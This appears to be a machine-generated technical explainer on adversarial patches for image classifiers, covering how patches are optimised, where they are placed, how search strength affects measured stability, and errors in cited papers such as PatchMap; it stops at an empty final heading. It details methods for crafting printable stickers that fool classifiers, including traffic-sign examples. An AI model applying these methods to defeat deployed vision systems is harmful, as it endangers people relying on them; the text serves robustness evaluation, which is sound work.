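# Adversarial patches as tests of prediction reliability in image classifiers

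## What a patch test does to a single prediction

An adversarial patch is a pattern pasted over a small region of an image to change the output of an image classifier, a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of categories. Researchers mostly study patches as attacks, but a patch can also test a single prediction. The tester runs the classifier on the image with and without the patch and compares the two outputs.

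In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana and a notebook on a table and ran the photograph through VGG16, an image classifier from 2014. VGG16 labelled it "banana" with 97% confidence. They then put a printed sticker on the table and took another photograph, which VGG16 labelled "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still there.

The sticker's resemblance to a toaster can explain only part of its effect on a classifier that must choose one label for an image containing two objects. As a control, Brown and colleagues pasted an ordinary picture of a toaster into test images, at random places and in a range of sizes. This picture produced the label "toaster" far less often than the optimised patches did.

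### From pixels to confidences

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes VGG16, a network that takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, which makes 150,528 numbers in total. After subtracting the average colour of the training images, the network applies 13 convolutional layers, which combine the values in small 3-by-3 windows using the same weights at every position. Five pooling steps, placed after some of these layers, shrink the grid by keeping only the largest value in each 2-by-2 window. Three final layers connect every unit to all the values in the layer before. The last has 1,000 outputs, one for each category in the ImageNet competition, a contest on a large collection of labelled photographs. Because of those final layers, every output depends on every part of the picture,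 so a sticker at the edge can alter the score for a banana in the middle.

The 1,000 outputs are raw scores, or logits, and can take any value. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. If z₁, z₂, … z₁₀₀₀ are the scores for an image x, then the confidence in class k is

conf(k, x) = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀)]

The predicted label is the class with the highest confidence. A class's confidence depends on the scores of all the classes, so "banana" can lose confidence because its own score fell or because the score for "toaster" rose. Confidences depend only on the differences between scores, since the ratio of two confidences is exp(difference between their scores).

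The banana figures therefore give minimum values for the gap between the two scores. In the first photograph, "toaster" had at most 3%, so the score for "banana" was higher by at least about 3.5. In the second, "banana" had at most 1%, so the score for "toaster" was higher by at least 4.6. The gap had shifted by at least 8 in total.

### The patched image

On a computer, the tester can paste the patch exactly and leave the rest of the picture alone. Call the image before any patch the clean image, x. The patched image is

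x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ p

Here p is an array that holds the pattern and has the same size as the image. The mask M is an array with 1 at every position inside the patch and 0 everywhere else, and ⊙ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. The patched image therefore takes its pixel values from p inside the patch and keeps the original values elsewhere. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) built its patched images this way, and *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) still uses the same construction.

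The formula replaces the pixels under the patch, so their original values are lost. A patch placed over the banana would hide part of the fruit and introduce a pattern, and either could lower the classifier's confidence. Karmon and colleagues put their single-image patches near the corners, where they were least likely to cover the main object. The banana demonstration fits the formula only approximately because it compares two separate photographs, and light or camera noise may have changed slightly across the whole image.

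Most earlier work on adversarial examples (inputs altered on purpose to produce a wrong output) used a very different kind of change from a patch. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved every pixel value up or down, in whichever direction increased the network's error. They changed each value by no more than 0.007 on the network's input scale, which is the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can store. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the result, a picture of a panda that shows no visible alteration but that the network labels "gibbon".

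Such tiny changes work because there are so many of them. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If n inputs each move by ε in the harmful direction, and the weights have average magnitude m, the sum moves by ε × m × n. A large image has a large n, so the sum can change a lot even when ε is too small to see.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for a patch. If the full pixel range is 1, one step on an 8-bit scale is 1/255, so moving every pixel value by one step shifts the sum by about 0.004 × m × n. If a patch covers 2% of the image and the pixels there start out mid-grey, each can move by half the range, which shifts the sum by up to 0.01 × m × n. By this estimate, a small patch can shift the sum two to three times as much as an invisible change to the whole image. Real networks are not linear, so the comparison is accurate to an order of magnitude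 at best.

An invisible change can alter any pixel, but only slightly, while a patch can alter pixels by any amount, but only a limited number of them. A prediction can hold up under one and fail under the other, so a claim that it is stable has to specify the kind of change. Brown and colleagues warned that defences built against small changes might not help against large local ones.

### What the tester knows about the classifier

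The formula does not specify the pattern p, so the tester usually searches for one with an optimisation procedure. How good a pattern the procedure can find depends on what the tester knows. In a white-box test, the tester has the model's weights and gradients and can calculate how each pixel in the patch affects the scores. In a black-box test, the tester has neither and may only be able to submit images and read the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the two terms by knowledge of the whole system, including its training data, and uses "gray-box" for everything in between.

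The toaster sticker was a white-box patch. Brown and colleagues optimised it on five classifiers at once, including VGG16. For their black-box comparison, they optimised patches on four classifiers and tried them on a fifth. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, used an attack between white-box and black-box on models that describe infrared images in words. They had no access to weights or gradients, but they could read the numerical features that the model extracted from each image. One shared patch degraded the models' labels, captions and answers to questions.

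A prediction that withstands a patch made for its own classifier has passed a harder test than one that withstands a patch made for other classifiers. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) took patches that other researchers had optimised on three older networks and pasted them onto 5,000 ImageNet pictures. VGG16's accuracy fell from 78.30% to 46.45%, while that of ViT-B/16, a newer transformer network, fell only from 85.10% to 82.68%. This result doesn't show that transformers resist patches, because none of these patches had been optimised against a transformer. NIST gives much the same reason for studying white-box attacks, which is that they show how a system performs against a worst-case adversary.

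### The confidence drop and the three outcomes

The simplest measure of what a patch did is the confidence drop. For a named class y, it is

drop = conf(y, x) − conf(y, x′)

A drop of 0 means that confidence in y stayed where it was, and a negative value means that it rose. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, take y to be the true class and report the largest drop over all the places they tried; the version here is for a single place. One could instead take y to be the label that the classifier gave the clean image. The two choices agree whenever that label was correct. For the banana, confidence went from 97% to at most 1%, a drop of at least 0.96. (Other measures work on the raw scores, because softmax squeezes large differences between scores into small ones near 0 and 1.)

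A measured drop in confidence applies only to the image, patch and position tested. Karmon and colleagues optimised a patch that changed a network's prediction from "lifeboat" at 89.2% to "Scotch terrier" at 99.8%, a drop of at least 0.89 in "lifeboat". When they shifted patches of this kind by one pixel, the network returned to the original label with high confidence. The patches could also take values outside the range of any real image, which the researchers compare to shining a very bright flashlight into someone's eye. A drop of 0.89 under those conditions is therefore little evidence of what a printed sticker would do.

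A patch can change the label, keep the label but lower the confidence, or leave both nearly unchanged. The third outcome needs a tolerance, because replacing even a few pixels nearly always shifts the confidence slightly. If the test is meant to detect harm, the third outcome also includes cases where the label stays the same and the confidence rises.

The label can change after a small drop in confidence and hold after a large one. Suppose a classifier gives a picture 40% for "banana" and 38% for "toaster", and a patch changes these to 37% and 41%. The label changes, although confidence in "banana" fell by only 0.03. If a patch lowers "banana" from 97% to 55% on another picture, the drop is 0.42 but the label holds, because no other class can have more than 45%. A label is certain to hold as long as its class keeps more than half of the confidence. Otherwise, it depends on how the rest is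 divided among the other classes. Recording only label changes would therefore miss the effect on the second picture, while recording only drops would make the first look almost unaffected.

"The label changes" can describe several different results. Karmon and colleagues tried about a hundred combinations of image, patch location and target class (the wrong label they wanted the network to give). The network gave the target class at least 90% confidence in 79% of them, ranked it first at any confidence in 91%, and gave some label other than the original in 98%. Any of these figures could be reported as the success rate.

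High confidence in the wrong label is partly a result of how the patches are made. Karmon and colleagues kept optimising each patch until confidence in the target class reached 90% or the attempts ran out. *IAP* (2025), which describes patches that blend into the picture, also set a threshold of 0.9, and its successful ImageNet attacks ended with an average confidence of 0.84 in the target class. The 99% confidence in "toaster" is also partly a result of the procedure, since the optimisation was meant to raise it.

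### Stability, correctness and reliability

Stability is how far a prediction on one image stays the same under a stated set of changes, and correctness is whether the label matches what is in the picture. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) calls a classifier "robust" at an image if every image within a given distance gets the same label, and "astute" if that label is also the true one. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) replaces the distance with any chosen region of altered images, which could contain every version of a photograph with a patch of a given size. The first banana prediction was correct but unstable. A prediction can also be wrong but stable. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a cliff warning sign that a classifier mistakes for a "no limit" sign, where a patch might leave the wrong label in place and stop the detector from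 flagging it.

A prediction's reliability is how far one can count on it being correct, usually without knowing the true label. Detavernier and De Bock (2025) point out in *Robustness quantification* that the user of a model with 99% accuracy still has to wonder whether the current case belongs to the other 1%. The model's confidence does not settle this by itself. If a classifier's confidence matched its accuracy, about 80 of every 100 predictions made with 0.8 confidence would be correct. But Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested a 110-layer network whose average confidence was well above its accuracy.

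Of stability, correctness and reliability, a patch test directly measures only stability, and only against the patches tried. Checking correctness requires the true label, which the test doesn't provide. Reliability has to be inferred, and stability supports that inference only to the extent that stable predictions are correct more often than unstable ones. Finding that out takes many labelled images.

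## How the patch is made

Engineers train an image classifier by adjusting its weights, while leaving the images unchanged, to raise its confidence in the correct class. A tester usually makes a patch with the same method, but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels under the mask to raise confidence in a wrong class.

### The search, step by step

Suppose the tester has a photograph of a banana and wants the label "toaster". The search can start from any pattern, such as random colours or the pixels already in the photograph. Each round has four steps:

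1. Paste the current pattern p into the photograph to get x′, and run the classifier on x′.
2. Take the logarithm of the confidence in "toaster", log conf(toaster, x′).
3. Calculate the gradient, which gives, for every pixel value in the patch, how fast this logarithm would rise if that value rose slightly.
4. Move every value a small step in the direction that raises the logarithm, and clip any value that leaves the range of a real image.

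The rounds continue until confidence in "toaster" passes a threshold or the budget runs out. A patch of 42 by 42 pixels has 5,292 colour values, and one backward pass through the network gives the gradient for all of them. A tester without access to the weights has to estimate the gradient from many trial images or guess.

The softmax formula shows how much changing each score helps the search. Raising the score for "toaster" by a small amount d raises log conf(toaster) by (1 − conf(toaster)) × d. Lowering the score for another class k by d raises log conf(toaster) by conf(k) × d. With "banana" at 97% and "toaster" at 1%, lowering the "banana" score therefore helps almost as much (0.97 × d) as raising the "toaster" score (0.99 × d). Once "toaster" reaches 99%, raising its score further adds only 0.01 × d, so progress slows. Karmon and colleagues used the raw scores instead of the softmax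 output, raising the target's score while lowering that of the leading class. They report that this sped up the search.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) calls an attack targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong prediction, and non-targeted (more often "untargeted") if any wrong prediction will do. The search for "toaster" is targeted. For an untargeted search, *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) lowers the margin of the correct class, which is its score minus the highest score among the other classes. The predicted label changes once the margin falls below zero.

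An untargeted search suits a stability test better than a targeted one, because any change of label counts. A failed targeted search shows only that the tester did not reach one particular label out of the 999 wrong ones, and some labels are much easier to reach than others. Karmon and colleagues tried patches for 14 target classes on various pictures. On pictures of bananas, the "baseball" patch succeeded 98% of the time and the "volcano" patch 6%. A tester who had tried only "volcano" would have judged the banana predictions very stable. The researchers suspect that a baseball is easier to imitate in a small area because its texture is local, while a volcano depends on its overall shape.

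### A patch for many images

Brown and colleagues wanted a sticker that would work in scenes they had never seen. They searched for the pattern

p̂ = arg maxₚ E[ log conf(ŷ, A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here ŷ is the target class, and A(p, x, l, t) is the image x after the tester has rotated or rescaled the pattern p by t and pasted it at location l. E is the average over random images, locations and transformations. Nobody can compute this average exactly, so in each round the tester draws an image, a location and a transformation at random and adjusts the pattern for that combination. Over many rounds, the adjustments that help only one combination tend to cancel out.

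Averaging over images keeps the pattern from depending on the contents of one picture. Without this averaging, Karmon and colleagues found that a patch made for one picture failed on another unless they also copied a border of the original picture around it. Averaging over locations removes the need for exact placement, whereas a shift of one pixel was enough to undo those same patches. Averaging over transformations helps the sticker work in photographs, where it may appear tilted or smaller, but only within limits. Brown and colleagues advise keeping their printed sticker within 20 degrees of upright.

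The logarithm also pushes the search towards pictures on which the patch is failing. It is about −0.1 when the classifier's confidence in the target class is 90% and −4.6 when it is 1%, so one picture at 1% lowers the average as much as more than forty pictures at 90%. But the objective is still an average, so a patch can score well on it and fail completely on a few pictures.

In the main experiment, Brown and colleagues trained the patch on five ImageNet classifiers (Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19) and averaged its success rate over the same five. They compared it with three alternatives: the black-box version, tested on the one classifier left out of its training; patches trained and tested on a single classifier; and the ordinary picture of a toaster. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random places into 400 randomly chosen test images.

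"Adversarial Patch" presents its success rates as a plot. Karmon and colleagues summarize the plot as showing that a white-box patch had to cover about 10% of the image to work about 90% of the time, and that a patch disguised as something harmless had to cover about 35%. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, 10% is a square about 71 pixels wide. With 400 images and a success rate of 90%, chance can shift the measured rate by about 3 points either way, so small gaps between the curves are weak evidence of a real difference.

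A universal, targeted patch needs this much area because the same patch must make the classifier output one chosen class across many different images. Brown and colleagues contrast it with an earlier experiment in which changing one pixel out of 1,024 was enough to fool a classifier on most images. That attack was untargeted, so any wrong class counted as success, and the attacker chose the pixel separately for each image.

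### A patch for one image

Karmon and colleagues first dropped all three averages and optimised each patch for one image at one location. They attacked Inception v3, which takes 299 by 299 pixel images, with a 42 by 42 pixel patch that covered about 2% of the image area. Each search ran for up to 10,000 rounds.

They then made universal patches of the same size. In each round, they drew one of 100 training images and a random location. They pasted each finished patch into the bottom right corner of 100 new images. Some patches could have any pixel values, and others had to stay within the range of real images.

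| Patch | Target class has at least 90% confidence | Target class ranks first | Original label lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-specific, any pixel value | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Universal, any pixel value | 43% | 89% | 100% |
| Universal, real pixel values only | 28.3% | 74.1% | 78.9% |

With unrestricted pixel values, the universal patches removed the original label as often as the image-specific ones, but they produced high confidence in the target class much less often. Restricting the universal patches to valid pixel values lowered their success rates by 15 to 21 percentage points. Only the last row applies to a patch that someone could print.

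### Worst cases and fair comparisons

An image-specific search looks for the worst case on one picture. For a given size and location, the best image-specific patch must do at least as much damage as any universal patch, because the universal pattern is one of the patterns that the search could have chosen:

maxₚ drop(p, x) ≥ drop(p_universal, x)

The best patch made for a specific image would make the prediction fail whenever a universal patch does, and might do so even when a universal patch does not.

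Universal patches are better for comparing predictions. If a tester runs a separate search for each of two pictures and finds a smaller drop on one, that picture may be more stable, or its search may have gone badly. Using the same patch on both pictures removes this doubt. In Karmon and colleagues' results for universal patches with real pixel values, the "baseball" patch succeeded 98% of the time on bananas and 18% on an academic gown. The "jaguar" patch succeeded 2% of the time on the gown, and the other twelve never succeeded on it. Both classes were tested with the same 14 patches, so the difference must come from the pictures and how the network responds to them.

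However, the ranking can depend on the patch. The "iPod" patch succeeded 91% of the time on bananas and 34% on barbershops, while the "milk can" patch succeeded 29% of the time on bananas and 63% on barbershops. A tester who chose one of these patches at random would have a 50% chance of misjudging which class is more stable, so a fair comparison needs several patches.

Image-specific and universal patches also differ in the computing time they need. *IAP* reports an average of 19 seconds to make one image-specific patch for a large transformer network on an A100 graphics processor. At that speed, making patches for the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet would take one processor 11 days. A universal patch needs one search, then a single run of the classifier per image. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) provides ready-made patches, so the tester can skip the search.

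### When the search fails

If a search finds a patch that changes the label, the patched image proves that the prediction is unstable. If the search finds nothing, a better search might still succeed, so the largest drop found is only a lower limit on the largest drop possible.

In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) make the same point about whole test sets: a gradient search gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly when patched. They showed how loose this bound can be by attacking a classifier with a defence that weakens sharp changes between neighbouring pixels before the image reaches the network. With 42 by 42 pixel patches in the corners, accuracy was 78% when the search ignored the defence and 14% when the search included the smoothing step in its gradient calculation.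 With 60 by 60 pixel patches, it fell from 71% to 3%. The classifier and the defence were the same each time, so the apparent stability came from a search that ignored the defence.

A related problem is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients give the search no useful direction even though harmful patches exist. A mild form can arise by accident when an untargeted search tries to lower the logarithm of the confidence in the correct class. The gradient with respect to that class's score is 1 minus the confidence, which is 0.03 for a banana at 97% and one in a million at 99.9999%. If the step size is proportional to the gradient, the search hardly moves at first, so a very confident prediction looks stable whether or not a harmful patch exists. The margin doesn't have this problem, because it falls by the same amount as the correct class's score.

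Croce and colleagues measured how much the choice of search method matters for the same images and patch size. They ran targeted attacks against a ResNet classifier, using 500 ImageNet images and patches of 40 by 40 pixels. Their own black-box method was a random search, which changes the pattern or its location at random and keeps the change only if it helps the attack. Each black-box method could query the classifier up to 50,000 times per image.

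| Search | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Black-box, reinforcement learning | 6.0% |
| Black-box, estimated gradients | 18.4% |
| Black-box, best random search | 55.6% |
| White-box, true gradients | 94.8% |

At least 39% of the pictures withstood the best black-box search but not the white-box one, and for the weakest black-box search the figure is at least 88%. The success rates of universal patches varied just as much. On VGG, the 50-by-50-pixel patches that Croce and colleagues made on another network succeeded at most 3.3% of the time, while patches of the same size made by random search, which queried VGG itself, succeeded 72.9% of the time.

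An attack with access to gradients isn't always stronger than one without. When Croce and colleagues allowed changes to any 50 scattered pixels instead of a patch, ResNet misclassified 95.8% of pictures after random search and 81.2% after the best white-box method. They attribute the difference to gradient methods' difficulty in choosing individual pixels.

Testers can't know that a search was strong enough, so they should at least report how extensive it was. *PatchGuard* (2020), for example, reports that its untargeted attack tried five random locations per image, ran 500 steps at each, and kept the best result. It also notes that trying every location would work better. Testers can also run the same search on a classifier known to be vulnerable. If the search fails there too, its failure on another classifier is not evidence that the other classifier is robust.

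### Patch generators in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work tries to make patches less conspicuous. This is useful for a stability test because an ordinary patch might change the label by hiding something important. If people can't tell the patched picture from the clean one, that explanation becomes unlikely. But requiring patches to look realistic also narrows the search, so failing to find one is even weaker evidence of stability.

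*IAP* starts from the picture's own pixels. It raises the classifier's confidence in the target class, lowers confidence in the true class and penalises visible changes, most heavily in smooth areas where people would notice them. Each update changes a pixel's brightness but keeps its basic colour. When patches covered 14% of the image, four networks gave the label "toaster" to at least 99% of the ImageNet pictures they had classified correctly without a patch. The patches are hard to see, but they cover seven times the area that Karmon and colleagues used.

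*IAP* measures visibility with SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images, and LPIPS, a distance based on the features that a neural network extracts. On the larger of the two transformer networks tested, the patched region had an SSIM of 0.97 with the original pixels, compared with 0.004 for a patch made by Karmon and colleagues' method. The researchers also showed pairs of clean and patched pictures to 28 people with a machine learning background, who could answer that both looked clean. The participants picked out the patched picture in 4.2% of pairs for *IAP* and 94.5% for a simpler method that limits how far each pixel value may move.

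In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to turn an ordinary image fragment into a patch that still resembles it. They counted a patch as realistic if at least 8 of 10 people judged that it blended into the scene. Their best success rates exceed 99%, but inconsistencies make the paper hard to rely on. The main text defines success as the classifier giving the target label, while the appendix defines it as the classifier giving any wrong label. One table gives 79.89% and another 99.89% for what appears to be the same test, with a patch in the centre of the image. The paper also calls the method black-box, although training uses the gradient of a loss that includes the attacked model's confidence.

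In tests by Kazoom and colleagues, patches trained with the full objective and placed at the most influential location succeeded 99.99% of the time. Success fell to 73.84% when the researchers removed the two parts of the objective that keep the patch realistic. The generator could have produced the same patches without those parts, so the search must have stopped before reaching the highest success rate possible without them.

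Other generators make realistic patches by using models that already produce natural-looking pictures. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) uses a latent diffusion model, which builds pictures from a compressed code. The search alters this code instead of the pixels, so the patches tend to look like the model's normal output. The paper adopted this method because its directly optimised patches had harsh textures that were hard to print. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) lists several diffusion-based patch generators, but they attack object detectors, which locate and label every object in a scene. Their success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well such patches work against single-label classifiers.

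*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack that starts with a small patch and enlarges it only when progress stalls. Applied to a classifier, this method would show the patch size at which a prediction changed, which is more informative than a pass or fail at one fixed size. That size is an upper limit on the smallest patch that works, because a better search might succeed with a smaller one.

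*InfraPatch* (2026), which attacks models that interpret infrared images, records the patch's area, the roughness of its pattern and the target class's lead over the next class. Its classification tests use only images that the model labels correctly without the patch and that don't already belong to the target class. An attack counts as successful only if the target class leads by more than 0.02, which excludes near-ties. A classifier can choose the wrong label from a difficult viewpoint even without a patch, so for untargeted tests *AdvScene* (2026) also reports how many additional failures the patch causes.

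## Where the patch is placed and how large it is

The searches described so far change the patch's pattern and mostly take its position as given. A tester can instead keep one finished patch, paste it at every position on a grid, and record the classifier's output each time. Plotting these outputs by position gives a vulnerability map, which shows where on the image this patch is most effective.

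Kimhi and colleagues released a large collection of such maps, called PatchMap. They took existing universal patches from *ImageNet-Patch*, each optimised towards a different target class, such as "plate" or "electric guitar". They used each patch at its original size of 50 by 50 pixels and shrunk to 25 by 25 and 10 by 10. Moving the patch in steps of two pixels over a 224-by-224 image gives 12,544 positions, in a grid of 112 by 112. The classifier was ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network.

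The August 2025 preprint describes a sweep of ten patches over all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In the December 2025 journal version, Kimhi and colleagues report using two patches, "Plate" and "Guitar", on 2,000 images. They ran all ten only in a trial on 50 images.

The same trial found no difference in results between two-pixel and one-pixel steps. The paper attributes this to ResNet-50's first layer, which also moves across the image in steps of two pixels. That can't be the whole reason, because such a layer still responds differently when the patch moves by one pixel. The explanation also wouldn't apply to vision transformers, which cut the image into fixed squares before processing it. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) cites evidence that a one-pixel shift can sharply reduce a patch's success on these networks.

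### Reading a map

Let x′ₖₗ be the image x with the patch at grid position (k, l), and let y be the true class. The worst-location drop is the largest confidence drop anywhere on the map:

worst drop(x) = maxₖₗ [ conf(y, x) − conf(y, x′ₖₗ) ]

A second measure, ASR_q, uses labels instead of confidences. For each clean-correct image (one that the classifier labels correctly without a patch), let s(x) be the share of positions at which the patch changes the label. Then

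ASR_q = share of clean-correct images with s(x) > q

If the patch changes an image's label at 10% of positions, the image counts towards ASR₀.₀₅ but not towards ASR₀.₂. At q = 0, the measure gives the worst-case result, because it counts every image whose label the patch changes in at least one position. The area under the curve from q = 0 to q = 1 is the average of s(x), which is also the success rate of a patch placed at random.

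The table gives the PatchMap results for ResNet-50. "Fooled" means that the label of a clean-correct image changed.

| Patch | Side (pixels) | Share of image covered | Fooled at a random position | Fooled at the worst position | Mean worst-location drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 50 | 5.0% | 39% | 84% | 0.62 |
| Plate | 25 | 1.2% | 19% | 79% | 0.60 |
| Plate | 10 | 0.2% | not given | 69% | 0.45 |
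| Guitar | 50 | 5.0% | 32% | 94% | 0.71 |
| Guitar | 25 | 1.2% | 19% | 82% | 0.62 |
| Guitar | 10 | 0.2% | not given | 71% | 0.48 |

At 50 pixels, "Guitar" fools the classifier on more images than "Plate" when each patch is placed at its most effective position in each image. "Plate" fools it on more images at random positions, because it works over a larger part of the images on which it can succeed. Which patch is more dangerous therefore depends on whether an attacker can choose the position.

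Patch size also affects the two rates differently. Halving the side of the "Plate" patch from 50 to 25 pixels reduces its success at random positions from 39% to 19%, but lowers its worst-position success by only five points. If both rates come from comparable images, which the paper doesn't make clear, dividing the first by the second gives the average share of positions where the patch works, among images where it works at all. That share is about 46% at 50 pixels and 24% at 25 pixels. The smaller patch therefore still works somewhere on most images, but at about half as many positions.

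Three sizes are too few to show whether the effect of size is gradual. It can be abrupt, as *TAPDreamer* (2026) found with models that control robots. When the patch grew from 3.35% to 3.96% of the image, the share of tasks that the robot completed fell from 65.60% to 3.85%. With random patterns of the same sizes, the share fell only from 90.80% to 89.25%. Tests at only 3% and 5% would not have shown how narrow the threshold was.

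### Guessing the weak place

A full map takes thousands of runs per image, so Kimhi and colleagues also tried to guess a weak place from the clean image alone, without access to the classifier. They used a segmentation model, which assigns every pixel to a type of object or to the background. Their rule pastes the patch where this model is most confident that the covered pixels belong to an object. This is the position with the largest sum of 1 − b(i) over the covered pixels, where b(i) is the model's confidence that pixel i belongs to the background.

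With the 50-pixel "Plate" patch on ResNet-50, the segmentation rule fooled 46% of the images that the model classified correctly without a patch, compared with 39% for random placement and 32% for the best of four preset offsets from the centre. An anonymous reviewer objected that random and preset placement are weak baselines. The maps provide a stronger one, since the same patch fools 84% of images when placed at each image's worst position. The segmentation rule's 7-point gain over random placement is about a sixth of the 45-point gain from worst-case placement.

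The rule is at least faster than searching iteratively for a position. In their reply to the reviewers, Kimhi and colleagues estimate that it adds about 40% to the running time, while iterative searches add 10 to 1,000 times the original running time.

The gain is small partly because much of an object is not weak. On the example maps, most of the largest drops fell on the object, but large parts of it had no such drop. Kimhi and colleagues suggest that distinctive parts, such as a dog's head, matter more than the rest, and a patch there also hides them from the classifier. Another limitation is that the segmentation model was trained on PASCAL VOC, which has 20 kinds of object, compared with ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

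Other cues for placing a patch work better on some models than on others. Kazoom and colleagues placed patches using Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to estimate how much each region of an image contributes to a class score. On ResNet-50, their 32-pixel patches succeeded 97.75% of the time at the Grad-CAM peak and 4.98% at random positions. On the transformer ViT-B/32, patches of the same size succeeded 33.39% of the time at the peak and 98.01% at the centre of the image. These figures don't isolate the effect of position, because the training procedure adapts the patch patterns to the Grad-CAM peak. Their results table also lists identical random-placement results for two transformers, which looks like a copying error.

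For palmprint recognition, *CAAP* (2026) found that the patch worked best at the centre of the image on all three models tested. Placement guided by the model's attention came next, ahead of random and corner placement. The palm is at the centre of these images, so the result may not extend to photographs in which the object can be anywhere.

### Errors in the PatchMap figures

Several numbers in the PatchMap paper are wrong or don't fit together:

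- **Patch area.** Both versions state that a 10-by-10 patch covers "barely 2%" of the image. It covers 100 of 50,176 pixels, which is 0.2%. A patch covering 2% would be about 32 pixels wide, and the sweep includes no such size.
- **Number of runs.** The full sweep in the preprint would take 50,000 × 10 × 3 × 12,544, or about 18.8 billion, runs of the classifier. The preprint reports 150 million in one place and 110 million in another, and explains the shortfall by batching and by discarding positions where the patch would stick out of the frame. Batching doesn't reduce the number of images to classify, and discarding those positions would remove only about 22%. The smaller scope in the journal version does explain the figures: 2,000 × 2 × 3 × 12,544 is 150,528,000, and discarding the same positions leaves about 118 million.
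- **Gain from segmentation.** The text gives an average gain over random placement of 8 points on the four standard models. The preprint's own table gives gains of 7, 6, 7 and 6 points for the 50-pixel "Plate" patch, an average of 6.5. The journal version changes one model's results, which lowers the average to 6, but keeps the 8 in the text. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, a version trained on attacked images, the gain is 3 points.
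- **Confidence drops.** For the 50-pixel "Plate" patch on ResNet-50, the journal version reports a mean drop of 0.63 at random positions and 0.62 at the worst position. No position can have a larger drop than the worst one, so the two averages must come from different images or different definitions, or one of them is wrong.
- **The 50-image trial.** The trial's table lists worst-position success rates of 0.82, 0.83 and 0.84 for three of the patches. With 50 images or fewer, one image changes the rate by at least 0.02, so these three values can't all be shares of the same images.

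Errors of this size can't explain the gap between 39% and 84%, but differences of a few points between patches or placement rules are much less certain. Anyone who recomputes ASR_q from the released maps also has to decide how to treat the edges, because the formula divides by all 12,544 grid positions, while a 50-pixel patch fits completely inside the image at only 7,744 of them.

### Why a maximum grows with the number of positions

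The 84% figure counts an image as fooled if the label changes at a single position out of thousands. Trying more positions can raise this figure but never lower it. If a patch changes the label at a share s of positions, the chance that n independent random positions include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If a patch at one position has a 1% chance of hitting a weak place, and positions are independent, then trying 100 positions has a 63% chance of finding at least one weak place, and trying 12,544 is practically certain to find one. Positions on a real grid are not independent, since two 50-pixel patches placed two pixels apart overlap by 96%, so the chance of success rises more slowly than this calculation predicts.

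The worst-location drop also grows with the number of positions tested. If a patch has no effect on average, and its effects at different positions are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected largest drop is about 1.0σ over 4 positions, 2.5σ over 100 and 3.9σ over 12,544. A positive worst-location drop therefore does not by itself show that the patch's pattern matters. A tester can check by sliding a plain or random square of the same size over the same grid and comparing the largest drops.

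The worst result across many patch positions is a real failure, but it is hard to compare with the worst result from a test that tried fewer positions. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) attacked a traffic-sign classifier with 8-by-8-pixel patches on 32-by-32-pixel images, restarting the attack 33 times per image and keeping the worst result. The error rate was 12.5% when the patch was always near the top left corner and 95.4% when each restart used a new random position. The random-position attack could test up to 33 positions per image for a weak one, while the fixed-position attack could only try different patterns in the same place.

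Restarts have a similar effect on classifiers trained to resist patches. Rao and colleagues trained one such network on small photographs of ten kinds of object, and going from 3 restarts to 30 raised its error rate from 18.1% to 33.0%. Each restart changed both the patch's position and its starting pattern, so the increase can't be attributed to position alone.

The increase from trying more positions must level off, because an image has a finite number of them. Experiments with rotated and shifted images illustrate this. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift per image. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76% to 31% when only the worst combination for each image counted. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*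 (2019) used a finer grid of 7,500 combinations, which lowered accuracy only slightly further than a coarser one. A patch tester can similarly refine the grid of positions until the maximum stops rising.

Reporting the whole distribution avoids much of this problem, because a finer grid estimates the same shares more precisely instead of pushing them up. It also distinguishes between images with the same maximum. Suppose two images both have a worst-location drop of 0.6, but one has drops above 0.5 at 40 positions and the other at 5,000. A randomly placed sticker would rarely harm the first prediction but often harm the second. The median is another measure that doesn't rise systematically with the number of attempts. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), for example, gives the median success rate over five random starts in its tests of patch content.

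### Optimising position and pattern together

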